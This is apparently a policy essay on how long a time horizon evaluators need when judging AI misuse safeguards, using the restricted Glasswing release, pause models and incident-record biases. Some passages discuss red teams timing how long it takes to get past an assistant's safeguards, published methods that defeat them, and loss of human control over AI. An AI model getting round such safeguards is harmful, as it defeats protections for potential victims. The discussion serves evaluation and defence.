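Doubling the window adds two percentage points, while doubling the defenders' speed adds 14. A developer who has already given defenders a year could therefore do more good by paying for engineers than by waiting another year. The last row uses the middle of AISI's range for the open-weight lag, which gives roughly even odds.

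These figures also depend on the constant rates, which imply that attackers are as likely to get a substitute in the first week as in any later week that they are still waiting. An open-weight release instead gives everyone a substitute on the same date. If every attacker got one after exactly 5.5 months, the 53% in the last row would rise to 68%. But installing a protection usually takes some minimum time, which would lower the defenders' chances in a short window.

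All these inputs are illustrative, and being ready first is only part of what matters. The formula describes one typical deployment and doesn't account for fixes that fail or selected defenders who leak the model. The selected group may also protect only some of the people at risk. Commey sets the group's reach at 0.48, on a scale where an open release scores 1.

The best policy depends heavily on the inputs. With the baseline inputs, Commey finds that early access for selected defenders beats permanent restriction and two kinds of immediate open release. But across 2,048 combinations of inputs, immediate open release with safeguards is best in 44% of cases, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent restriction in 18%, and open release with minimal restrictions in 7%.

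These percentages depend on which combinations of inputs Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. With a narrower range of inputs, permanent restriction is best in 8% of cases, and with a wider range in 32%. Permanent restriction does best when opportunistic attackers would do a lot of damage with an open model. Commey's model helps identify what an evaluator needs to measure, but it can't be used to choose a policy until someone has made those measurements.

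### Pauses that produce no safety knowledge

A delay can also increase total harm if the danger continues during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows this in a model of pauses in AI development. The harm in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, not misuse, but the value of waiting again depends on what people achieve in the meantime.

Gan measures danger by the hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). During a pause, the current model stays in use and still poses some danger. Meanwhile, safety research produces knowledge that makes this model and all later ones safer.

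If development then resumes exactly as it would have gone, a pause lowers H only when

g × (hazard still ahead) > (current monthly hazard)

where g is the monthly growth of safety knowledge. If g is zero, the left side is zero and the pause only adds exposure.

In Gan's example, development at full speed has a cumulative hazard of 1.386, or a 75% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.018 from continued use of the current model. But each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so the year cuts the 1.386 to 0.493. The total is about 0.511, or a 40% chance of catastrophe.

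Gan took the 40% as an input from the judgment of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the productivity of safety research to match it. The example shows how productive the research would have to be for a year's pause to have that effect. If the research produced nothing, the same pause would raise the probability slightly, from 75% to about 75.7%.

The increase is small because the pause comes early, when the current model is not very dangerous. Waiting would then be justified if research removed just 0.2% of later hazard each month. By month 16 of the 18-month period, pausing adds more risk than it removes even at the higher rate of 8.3%, because the current model is very dangerous and little later hazard is left to remove.

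There is an exception if the developer's computing power keeps growing during the pause, because the developer can then spend less time at each of the later, more dangerous stages. In that version of the model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points even if research produces nothing. This relies on the assumption that faster progress doesn't make each advance more dangerous, and Gan notes that the result could reverse if that assumption is dropped.

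Gan's 8.3% corresponds to q in measure A. At that rate, A's six-month delay would cut its total to just under 600 incidents, about the same as C's. But neither Gan nor the AI Futures Project estimated how quickly defences against misuse improve, and an evaluator needs records from a real delay to do so.

### What Project Glasswing did with its head start

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, according to Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, describes the aim as letting companies find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The head start in writing exploits lasted about five months, until Zhipu published GLM-5.3.

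Finding possible flaws was much faster than fixing them. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives the following figures for open-source software on 2 November.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---:|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

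Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review, so some of those may be false alarms. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of fixes, 217, because it counts the entries marked as fixed in the project's public ledger. The dashboard figure covers all the reported flaws for which Anthropic knows maintainers have released a fix. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) led with the lower number. On either count, maintainers had fixed only a small share of the reported flaws.

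How good the results look again depends on the date. In early June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the number of reported flaws at 1,596, of which maintainers had fixed 97. By November, the share fixed had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting for a fix had tripled to about 4,500. The comparison is approximate because the counting changed. A count from around the release of GLM-5.3 is more relevant than either for judging the head start, and on 8 September VulnCheck found 202 entries marked as fixed.

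Checking took much of the time. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. The company began offering free scans to open-source projects that ask for them. VulnCheck objects that this moves the checking to maintainers, and reports that the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* see fixing flaws as the main bottleneck. In Commey's terms, a powerful model for finding flaws had raised m less than its number of discoveries suggests.

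If future harm fell in proportion to the share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed, the 12% fixed in seven months would make q just under 2% a month. Measure A would then end at about 890 incidents, above B's 700. But this estimate could be far too low or too high.

It could be too low because the dashboard covers only open-source software. The dashboard leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*, on the German site KIberblick). By early June, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to Davison. Anthropic said that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. These reports are encouraging, but they come from companies with an interest in the project's success and don't show how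 much harm the patches prevented.

The estimate could be too high because a published fix protects only the people who install it. Some of the flaws might also never have mattered. VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Attackers may have exploited so few because the flaws were of little use to them, because the fixes came in time, or because they hadn't got round to the others yet.

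The counts also don't show what would have happened without the restriction. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, many more defenders could have used it, including the schools and hospitals that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about. They might have fixed more flaws, but attackers would have had the same model from the first day. Schneier disputes that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers may have had a substitute all along, in which case the restriction gave defenders little or no extra time.

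VulnCheck had warned that other people would find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. It points to a rise in entries marked as duplicates, from 2 in September to about 1,670 in November, as possible evidence that others were finding the same flaws. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says that many of the reported findings were duplicates of other Anthropic findings, so the rise can't show how often outsiders found a flaw independently.

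An evaluator could estimate the benefit more directly by testing GLM-5.3 on the April 2026 versions of many programs and counting how many of the flaws it could exploit developers had fixed by September. Repeating this on similar programs that nobody had scanned with Mythos would show how many fixes to expect without the project. The tests would have to run offline, since GLM-5.3 could otherwise look up flaws that developers had disclosed with their fixes.

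## Choosing the horizon

Attackers have had GLM-5.3 for only a few months, and maintainers have not yet fixed most of the flaws that Anthropic reported. An evaluator judging the restriction on Mythos Preview therefore has to decide how far ahead to look. The full horizon has no announced end date, so evaluators need a way to estimate in advance when it will end.

### A procedure

The evaluator should start with the decision that the evaluation serves. A very short horizon is enough for deciding whether to keep a filter running next month, but choosing between an access restriction and a patching programme requires a long one. Both options must be judged over the same horizon, so it has to be long enough for the one whose effects last longer.

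The next step is to list everything that could end each measure's effect. For the restriction on Mythos Preview, the list would include a rival's hosted model, a leak, an open-weight model of similar ability, a decision by Anthropic to lift the restriction, and defenders fixing the flaws that attackers wanted to use. Some attackers find an alternative much later than others, so the horizon has to extend until the last sizeable group has found one.

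Once a delay ends, harm takes time to catch up. Suppose a scam group loses six months of work and can afterwards work 25% faster than usual. It needs 6/0.25 = 24 months to make up what it lost. If it could double its pace, it would need only six months, and if it couldn't work any faster, it would never catch up. The catch-up period can therefore be several times longer than the delay.

Evaluators should fix the horizon, and write down their reasons, before they see any results. In the invented example, a supporter of measure A could otherwise choose month 24 and a supporter of measure C could choose month 36, and both choices would sound reasonable. If an unlisted event later turns out to matter, extending the horizon makes sense as long as the evaluator also keeps the result for the original one.

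The last step is to lengthen the horizon and check that the ranking stays the same. A small extension can miss a change in the ranking. For example, extending the horizon from 18 months to 24 would leave the order at A, B, C, but doubling it to 36 months would reverse the order. The extension should include at least one more event from the list, or double the horizon if no events are left.

### The procedure applied to measures A, B and C

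In the example, about 99% of the baseline's incidents have occurred by month 44. Measure A delays each incident by six months, so the procedure gives a horizon of about 50 months. At that point, harm under A is 0.7% lower than under the baseline, close to the true difference of zero.

An earlier date would have given a worse estimate, either 15% less harm at month 36 or about 1% less at month 48. Someone who only had to pick one of the three measures could have stopped at month 36, when the measures were already ranked correctly. But an official who was also considering doing nothing would have credited A with preventing 141 incidents and might have kept paying for it.

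### Stopping when the gap settles

Evaluators could instead use the data to decide when to stop. For example, they might stop once the gap between a measure and the baseline has changed by less than 5% in three months. For measure A, that happens at month 28, during the short plateau around the gap's peak. A then appears to have cut harm by 46% and still ranks first.

The same kind of rule could have stopped the Kilifi malaria trial after its fourth year, just before the worst of the rebound among children with higher exposure.

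A better rule also requires harm to have nearly stopped. For example, the evaluator could wait until the most recent six months account for less than 1% of total harm, under both the baseline and the measure. For A, this happens at month 55, when it appears to reduce harm by only 0.2%. Everyday fraud may never stop, so for that kind of harm the evaluator could wait until the monthly number of incidents has matched the baseline for a full year.

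Even the better rule fails if the rebound comes late enough. Suppose measure D restricts access to a model that some attackers need, and that these attackers would cause 30% of all incidents. No comparable model appears until month 60, when the attackers' targets are still unpatched. Until then, D's curve is identical to B's. An evaluator following the rule stops at month 49 and reports a lasting reduction of 30%. The other 300 incidents take place over the following years, bringing D's final total to 1,000.

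An evaluator could not tell B from D using any incident record from before month 60. They would need to know that D's effect depends on there being no substitute. A stopping rule is therefore safe only after the listed events have happened, or after the evaluator has good reason to think they never will.

### Calendar horizons and event horizons

A calendar horizon ends on a fixed date, such as two years after the measure begins. An event horizon ends a set time after something happens, for example twelve months after a comparable model becomes available without the safeguard.

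GLM-5.3 could count as the comparable model for the restriction on Mythos Preview. It came out about five months after the restriction began, so the event horizon would end after about 17 months, in September 2027. A two-year horizon would cover the same catch-up period and end about seven months later, in April 2028. But if the comparable model had taken 18 months to appear, the two-year horizon would have included only six months of catching up.

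An event horizon suits a measure whose effect will end at an unknown time. It also makes it harder to choose a flattering date. A calendar horizon is better when the harm is tied to a particular date, as with election interference, or when the evaluator already knows roughly how long the effect lasts. It is also easier to put in a contract or a budget, because everyone knows when the result will arrive.

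Round numbers can hide how much depends on the exact date. One of Commey's examples compares how much an immediate public release would add to the expected capability of attackers and defenders at a given date. A release adds nothing for people who would have found a substitute by then, so the amount added at time t is

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to the group and λ is the rate at which its members find substitutes. In the example, sophisticated attackers get five times as much use from the model as defenders do. They find a substitute in six months on average, and defenders take two years. After one year, the release has added 0.68 units for attackers and 0.61 for defenders. Extending the same calculation to two years gives 0.09 and 0.37. The order changes at about 13 months, so an evaluator who chose one year because it is a round number would have the order that is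 about to reverse.

When a horizon ends at an event, people may disagree about whether the event has happened. An evaluator who wanted a model to match Mythos Preview across a broad range of cyber abilities, not only at building exploits, might have waited for Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of GLM-5.3, which would have ended the horizon a month or two later. The date of a release can also be ambiguous. Moonshot AI offered the earlier Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, but recommended at least 64 AI chips to run it. Commey suggests recording when each model is announced, when people can use it online, when its weights come out, and when a particular group can use it. An evaluator can then say in advance which of these dates counts.

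The event also has to be one that will happen. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier models, whose developers spend more on training every year, with models trained on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes, the fixed-budget models eventually catch up. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap closes only if ability grows more slowly than the double logarithm of computing power, which is itself extremely slow. A horizon that lasts "until open models match the frontier" might therefore never end.

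A fixed level of ability is safer. In the same model, the cheaper systems reach any level that the frontier has reached, but they may take a long time. If effective computing power grows ninefold a year at the frontier and threefold a year on a fixed budget, a level that takes the frontier one year takes the cheaper systems two, and a level that takes it three years takes them six, so the lag would grow from one year to three. Real open-weight developers don't have fixed budgets, and AISI found that their lag had recently shortened, so this example is a warning about long forecasts, not a prediction.

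An evaluator can combine the two kinds of horizon by choosing an event and setting a time limit, such as five years, for reporting what is known. If the event hasn't happened by then, the evaluator should present the result as incomplete.

### Rules from health economics

Health economists have had to settle the same question, because clinical trials often end long before a treatment's effects do. NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to pay for, says in its current manual that the horizon should be long enough "to reflect all important differences in costs or outcomes". If one treatment keeps patients alive longer than another, this usually means modelling the rest of the patients' lives. NICE accepts a shorter horizon if the treatments have the same effect on survival and their other differences last only a relatively short time.

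Companies often have to extrapolate beyond their trial data to meet this requirement. NICE asks for several scenarios, including one in which a treatment gives no further benefit after patients stop using it. It also warns that a horizon shorter than the expected effect doesn't usually give the best estimates.

The NICE approach needs one change before evaluators apply it to misuse. "No further benefit" is a cautious assumption for many treatments, but for a misuse mitigation it would mean that harm continues at the baseline's pace, so any gap at the end of the data would be permanent. Three simple scenarios would have the following implications for the invented example, with data up to month 24.

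| Assumption after month 24 | Incidents A prevents | Incidents B prevents | Incidents C prevents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Percentage reduction stays the same | 600 | 300 | 200 |
| No further benefit | 300 | 150 | 100 |
| All missing harm returns | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What actually happens | 0 | 300 | 400 |

None of the three scenarios puts C first. They fail because each applies the same assumption to all three measures, even though the measures work differently. Evaluators need at least one scenario per measure based on how that measure works, such as a six-month delay for A.

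Separate rules cover what researchers should disclose. The *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022) has a 28-item checklist. Researchers should report the time horizon "and why appropriate" and, where applicable, how that choice affected the findings. They should also report whether they had an analysis plan and where readers can find it, which would help show whether they chose the horizon in advance.

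The checklist doesn't set a minimum horizon, so a study could follow it perfectly and still use a horizon that is too short. Husereau and colleagues stress that the checklist is not a tool for judging methods. They also cite a sample of 50 articles that mentioned the earlier version of CHEERS, and only 42% of those had used it appropriately. Evaluators of AI safeguards would do well to adopt both approaches, because readers can easily criticise a disclosed horizon and NICE's rule gives them grounds to do so.

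### Methane over 20 or 100 years

Climate accountants use a time horizon to compare greenhouse gases. A gas's global warming potential is the warming influence of one ton of it, added up over the chosen horizon, relative to that of one ton of carbon dioxide. Methane traps far more heat per ton than carbon dioxide but lasts only about 12 years on average. A longer horizon therefore increases carbon dioxide's total by a much larger proportion than methane's.

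The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, gives methane a 100-year global warming potential (GWP) of 29.8 if it comes from fossil sources and 27.0 if it doesn't. Its latest assessment also gives a value of 27.9, which leaves out the carbon dioxide that methane eventually turns into, as Gillenwater and Benchimol (2024) explain in *Which methane GWP value do I use?* Over 20 years, the GWP is about three times as high. The 100-year values are uncertain by about 11 points either way, so choosing between 20 and 100 years changes the value much more than any of the scientific refinements do.

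In May 2026, New York State amended its 2019 climate law to compare greenhouse gases over a horizon of 100 years instead of 20. The law had counted a ton of methane as 84 tons of carbon dioxide. The new figure will be 27.9 if the state follows the latest IPCC report. The two numbers come from different IPCC reports, but the longer horizon accounts for nearly all of the difference.

Columbia Law School's *Unpacking New York State’s Rollback of its Landmark Climate Law* (2026) shows how much the new accounting improves the state's reported record. Under the old method, New York had cut its emissions by 14.8% between 1990 and 2023, compared with 24% under an international method close to the new one. Its reported emissions for 2023 also fall by 46%. The change in horizon explains only part of this, because the state also stopped counting emissions from producing and transporting the fossil fuels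 it imports.

New York lengthened its horizon when it was behind on its targets and a court had ordered it to issue overdue regulations. Speakers from the natural gas industry said the longer period would benefit them, S&P Global reported. Both horizons are in common use, and a legislature may change its mind, but these circumstances justify suspicion. A company that lengthened or shortened the horizon for its own safeguard after a disappointing result would deserve similar suspicion, even if the new horizon was easy to defend.

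Gillenwater and Benchimol say that no choice between 20 and 100 years is objectively correct, because the choice depends on how people weigh present against future generations. They call the IPCC's standard periods of 20, 100 and 500 years "reasonable but still arbitrary". Balcombe, Speirs and colleagues, in *Methane emissions*, list the need to pick a period as a criticism of global warming potential.

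The horizon for a misuse mitigation is usually less arbitrary than the one in climate accounting. Some of today's carbon dioxide will still be in the air in 10,000 years, so climate accountants have to choose a cutoff. An access restriction normally stops mattering within a few years, and evaluators can look for evidence of when. How much to discount later harm is still a value judgment, but that judgment doesn't have to set the horizon.

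### Why an annual risk figure is not a total

Developers may express the risk from misuse as an amount of harm per year. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues shows how they could calculate it. Their "uplift model" covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts estimate how many attempts such people make each year (a), the damage from a success (D), how long people are willing to spend on an attempt, and the chance of success after t months of work, p(t). The annual risk is then

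R = a × D × (average of p(t) over everyone who makes an attempt)

Developers calculate R with no AI assistant and again with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, or the extra risk from deploying the assistant. To find p(t) for the safeguarded assistant, they hire a red team to try to get past the safeguards and measure how long this takes. They then add this to the time the task takes with an unrestricted model. If the task takes one month with an unrestricted model and getting past the safeguards takes another month, someone using the safeguarded assistant needs two months to reach the same chance of success.

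The following numbers are invented. Suppose people make 100 attempts a year, half lasting one month and half lasting six, and the safeguards double the time needed for any given amount of progress.

| Situation | Chance of success after 1 month | Chance after 6 months | Successes per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No assistant | 0.5% | 3% | 1.75 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1% | 6% | 3.5 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 12% | 7 |

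The safeguarded assistant adds 1.75 successes a year, and the safeguards prevent 3.5 a year compared with releasing the assistant without them.

These rates apply to present conditions because the risk model uses a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly over time. Someone who fails this year doesn't add to next year's attempts, and nobody waits for a better AI model, so the results can't include postponed harm. If an equally capable AI model without safeguards came out after five months, the safeguards would have prevented about 1.5 successes by then, not 3.5. If everyone they had stopped tried again with the new model, the number prevented in the end could be close to zero.

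Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if someone publishes a method that defeats all the safeguards. In their example, risk takes three months to pass the acceptable threshold, so a developer who responds within one month has enough time. They assume that the new method doesn't change how often people make attempts. If many people had been waiting for such a method, the risk would rise faster.

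A cautious estimate for deciding whether an assistant is safe enough to deploy can overstate the benefit of its safeguards. If experts err on the high side and assume 200 attempts a year instead of 100, the assistant looks twice as dangerous, but its safeguards also appear to prevent 7 successful attempts a year instead of 3.5.

Comparing annual figures can also rank measures in the wrong order. A safeguard that prevents 3.5 successes a year for five months prevents about 1.5 in total, even if none of those successes happens later instead. A patching programme that prevents one a year for five years prevents five. To turn a rate into a total, an evaluator has to estimate how long the effect will last and how many of the people who fail will try again.

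### Objections to long horizons

Choosing a safety measure by its results at a fixed date involves a forecast, because it assumes that harm that hasn't appeared by then won't appear later. Forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they extend, but even an uncertain estimate of total harm over the full horizon shows readers that the answer could change. If reasonable scenarios put different measures first, the evaluator should say that the evidence doesn't settle the ranking. The unreliability of long forecasts is a reason not to extend the horizon beyond what the procedure requires, since doing so adds uncertainty without capturing any more of the measure's effects.

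Over five years, new technology, police work and the state of the economy could all change the amount of misuse more than one safeguard does. The baseline should include those changes. If the evaluator has estimated it well, they cancel out of the comparison, but chance variation remains. In the invented example, measure B's final gap of 300 incidents is about seven times its standard error, assuming that incidents occur independently. If the evaluator also counted 1,000 unrelated incidents a year under both B and the baseline, the gap would be less than three times its standard error after five years and about twice after ten. The evaluator can limit this variation by counting only harm that the measure could affect and stopping once its effect has ended.

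Estimating the baseline also gets harder with time. The comparison group may adopt the same safeguard, or attackers may shift to targeting that group. Evaluators may then have to use the early comparison to estimate how the measure works and rely on a model for later years. This is a drawback of a long horizon and a reason to collect good data on the comparison group while it is still unaffected.

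A three-year evaluation can be useful even if developers replace their models within months, though they might also object that it would judge a product nobody uses. Some effects of a safeguard, such as patches, can outlast the model. Developers also tend to carry safeguards over from one model to the next, and they need to know whether the approach works.

If a developer restricts every new model in the same way, attackers may stay several months behind for as long as the policy lasts. The evaluator can then track each capability separately, from the release of the restricted model until attackers have had a substitute for long enough to catch up. To judge the whole policy, the evaluator needs a horizon that extends past the last restricted model. Otherwise the total will always count some harm as prevented while the latest restriction is still holding it back.

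Officials can judge a measure over its full horizon without waiting for that period to end, because the horizon is the period that their estimate covers. This answers the most practical objection, that decisions can't wait. NICE makes recommendations using lifetime estimates for patients who are still alive. An official choosing between A and C at month 12 could do the same, using evidence about how long A's delay lasts and how much harm C's fixes will prevent.

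The official should also decide what would reopen the question. Commey recommends that developers state the horizon when they decide whether to release a model, and that they review the decision if circumstances change. Reasons for a review include new foreign open-weight models, a large fall in the cost of running a model, evidence that people are removing its safeguards, and defenders failing to install promised protections. This works best when the first choice is reversible, since a developer can lift a restriction later but can't recall published weights.

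### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

All of this assumes that harm comes as many separate incidents, and that attackers and defenders carry on after each one. A single catastrophe could invalidate the comparison. If an attack killed so many people that governments shut down most AI services, routine misuse would fall sharply, and a count of incidents could make the measure that allowed the attack look best. Medical researchers who study relapse have a similar problem, because patients who die can no longer relapse.

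Evaluators should therefore estimate the chance of a catastrophe separately from the total of ordinary harm. Incident records will help little with estimating that chance, because even after five years without a catastrophe, the yearly chance could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. The estimate has to come from evidence about what attackers could do, such as capability tests and studies of near misses.

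A longer horizon can also hide the benefit of reducing this kind of risk. Suppose the annual chance of catastrophe is always 2% under one measure and always 1% under another.

| Horizon | Chance of catastrophe at 2% a year | Chance at 1% a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 years | 18% | 10% |
| 100 years | 87% | 63% |
| 500 years | over 99.9% | 99% |

The chance of a catastrophe within 500 years is almost the same under the two measures, although the safer one doubles the average time before one from 50 years to 100. Those extra years matter to the people who live in them, and they give society more time to remove the danger. Reporting the chance of a catastrophe by each of several dates is therefore more useful than reporting only the final total.

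Commey's model also counts irreversible losses separately from ordinary misuse, as a one-time penalty on each release policy in addition to its continuing harms and benefits. With Commey's baseline inputs, the penalty is 0.38 for an immediate open release with safeguards. That policy scores −1.11 overall, compared with −1.46 for permanent restriction. Nearly doubling the penalty, to about 0.73, would make permanent restriction score higher. Commey chose 0.38 as an illustration, and tracking ordinary incidents, however long it continued, would not show whether 0.73 is closer to the truth.

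## Estimating harm from incomplete records

In the invented example, the evaluator learns of every incident on the day it happens. Nobody has records like that for AI misuse. Evaluators rely on public databases, company reports and police figures, each of which leaves out a different part of the harm. A gap that affects the baseline and the measure equally cancels out when the evaluator compares them, but gaps that change over time or result from the measure itself distort the comparison.

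### What the available records leave out

Incident databases collect published accounts of harm involving AI. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that because such databases rely on media coverage, they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking companies. Coverage also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI produces more reports, while individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine.

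Entries in an incident database can represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 12 covered between about 10,000 and 110,000 cases, because some entries described groups of users. Entry counts can also be too high, because databases may list related events separately, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026).

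AI providers can see misuse that never reaches the news, but they rarely see the victims. They publish selected cases and counts of banned accounts. They can also count blocked requests, but that count is an even weaker proxy for harm. A scammer who rewords a refused request twenty times adds twenty to the count, while requests that get past the filter aren't counted.

Police figures are based on victims' complaints. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025, and SecureWorld's *FBI* gives the total as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. The FBI said the figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims may not know that a scammer used AI, so better fakes could reduce the number of complaints that mention it.

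A count can also jump for reasons that have little to do with misuse. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 67,000 reports of child exploitation linked to generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning material collected for training AI models. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Amazon said that none of its 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 concerned AI-generated material. Without Amazon's reports, the total still rose about sixfold, but the remaining reports include attempts and many that don't explain how anyone used AI.

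New laws will fill only some of these gaps. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU and California require companies to report certain serious AI incidents, but neither requires the authorities to publish the individual reports.

An evaluator can calculate how much missing incidents could change a result. Suppose the records contain 500 incidents under the baseline and 350 under measure B. If the records include the same share of incidents in both cases, the 30% reduction is correct, however small that share is. But if each count could include between half and all of the incidents, the true result could be anywhere from a 65% reduction to a 40% increase. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends similar bounds, which widen as the unreported share grows.

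### How a reporting lag flatters a delay

The *reporting lag* is the time between a harmful event and its appearance in the records. In the invented example, if every incident takes three months to appear, an evaluator at month 24 sees only the incidents that happened by month 21.

| At month 24 | Baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Incidents that have occurred | 500 | 200 | 350 | 400 |
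| Incidents in the records | 333 | 111 | 233 | 300 |
| True reduction so far | – | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Reduction in the records | – | 67% | 30% | 10% |

The lag makes A look better because A's apparent benefit shrinks with time, and it makes C look worse because C's benefit is still growing. B's percentage never changes, so the lag doesn't affect it. The evaluator also sees changes in ranking three months late. B's total falls below A's at about month 32, but the records don't show this until about month 35.

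A measure can also change how long incidents take to appear in the records. If it pushes attackers from a hosted model to one on their own computers, investigators lose the provider's logs and may take longer to discover that AI was involved. Suppose incidents under B took six months to appear while baseline incidents still took three. At month 24, the records would contain 140 incidents under B and 333 under the baseline. The apparent reduction would be 58%, almost twice the true one.

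Public-health agencies correct for late reports by *nowcasting*, which means estimating how many recent cases have not yet been reported. If only a fifth of a month's incidents normally reach the database by the end of that month, the evaluator multiplies that month's count by five. Abraham and colleagues used five as the maximum correction for deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio made with AI. Since 2021, half of the deepfake incidents had appeared within about a day and 97.7% within four months. For self-driving cars, the average lag was 170 days, nearly as long as the delay that measure A causes. An evaluator therefore needs to measure the lag for the particular harm being studied.

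Nowcasting corrects only the count of past harm. Even perfect nowcasting would lower A's apparent reduction from 67% to 60%, although A's final reduction is zero.

### Correcting for media attention

Abraham and colleagues also tried to find out whether deepfake incidents had become more common or people had just become more likely to report them. They used 296 incidents in the AI Incident Database from March 2017 to September 2025 and fitted the model

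log(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × attention + log(exposure)

Here t is time, and attention is the volume of Google searches for "deepfake". Exposure is a rough measure of how available the tools were, based on the popularity of eight deepfake and voice-cloning programs on the software site GitHub. The researchers then compared the number of incidents each month with the model's prediction. The difference rose in March 2022, about a year before the surge in the raw counts, and stayed high on average for the remaining 43 months.

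The model predicted 88% more incidents when search interest was one standard deviation higher, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no relationship. It is also hard to interpret, because serious incidents make people search for the topic. Correcting for attention can therefore remove some of the real increase in harm along with the extra reporting.

To check whether late reports affected their result, Abraham and colleagues dropped the last four months of data, and the period after March 2022 still counted as high-risk. This supports the finding of a long-term rise, since four months barely affect an average over 43 months. The check would be less useful for judging a delay, because a recent rebound would appear in the dropped months. In the invented example, an evaluator at month 24 who dropped four months would be back at month 20, when A seemed to have cut harm by 68%.

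Abraham and colleagues say that no adjustment can fully separate a real increase from people watching more closely during a wave of publicity. Early deepfakes received less coverage, which may exaggerate the later rise. Their method also weights an academic demonstration the same as a multimillion-dollar fraud.

The AI Incident Database could be tested against better records only for self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report every collision during testing. Monthly counts in the two sources had a correlation of 0.12. In October 2023 Cruise suspended its driverless cars, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The database showed a small rise in self-driving incidents over the next six months because of the news coverage. The rise was well within the range of chance, but an evaluator using only the database would have missed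 the fall in Cruise's collisions.

### Many small harms

Some harm is missing from the records because no single event seems serious enough to report. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. One of its ten cases was the use of Grok, an AI model with an image generator, to make sexualised images of people without their consent. At the peak, users made about 6,700 images an hour. Gomez and colleagues rate the images together at 4 or 5 on a five-level scale, but one image might rate only a 2 or 3, so an official who assessed each image separately might never escalate the case.

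Their solution is to group incidents that share a cause and occur within a set period. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to do this for computer failures. But grouping doesn't fully solve the scoring problem. When Gomez and colleagues applied a scale with numerical definitions, the Grok case reached level 3 in several categories of harm but level 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine those ratings.

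California's law on frontier AI has a similar gap, because its $1 billion damage threshold applies to a single incident. A fraud that took $2,000 from each of 600,000 people would cost $1.2 billion, but the authorities might never treat it as one incident.

Reporting thresholds can make a safeguard look effective when it has only changed the size of each crime. Suppose a database includes only losses above $100,000. If a group stops stealing $1 million from one company and instead takes $1,000 from each of 1,000 people, the recorded loss falls from $1 million to zero. Evaluators can avoid this error by estimating total losses or the number of victims from a source without a threshold, such as a sample of bank records.

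Even that would miss harm that doesn't occur as distinct events. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes how manipulation could build up over many conversations, each acceptable by itself. To measure this, researchers would have to follow the same people over time.

### Harm that leaves the evaluator's data

When attackers switch to another provider's model, the original provider can mistake the switch for a reduction in harm. If 1,000 scams a year involve its model and 400 of them move to other providers' models, it sees a 40% fall even though no scams have stopped.

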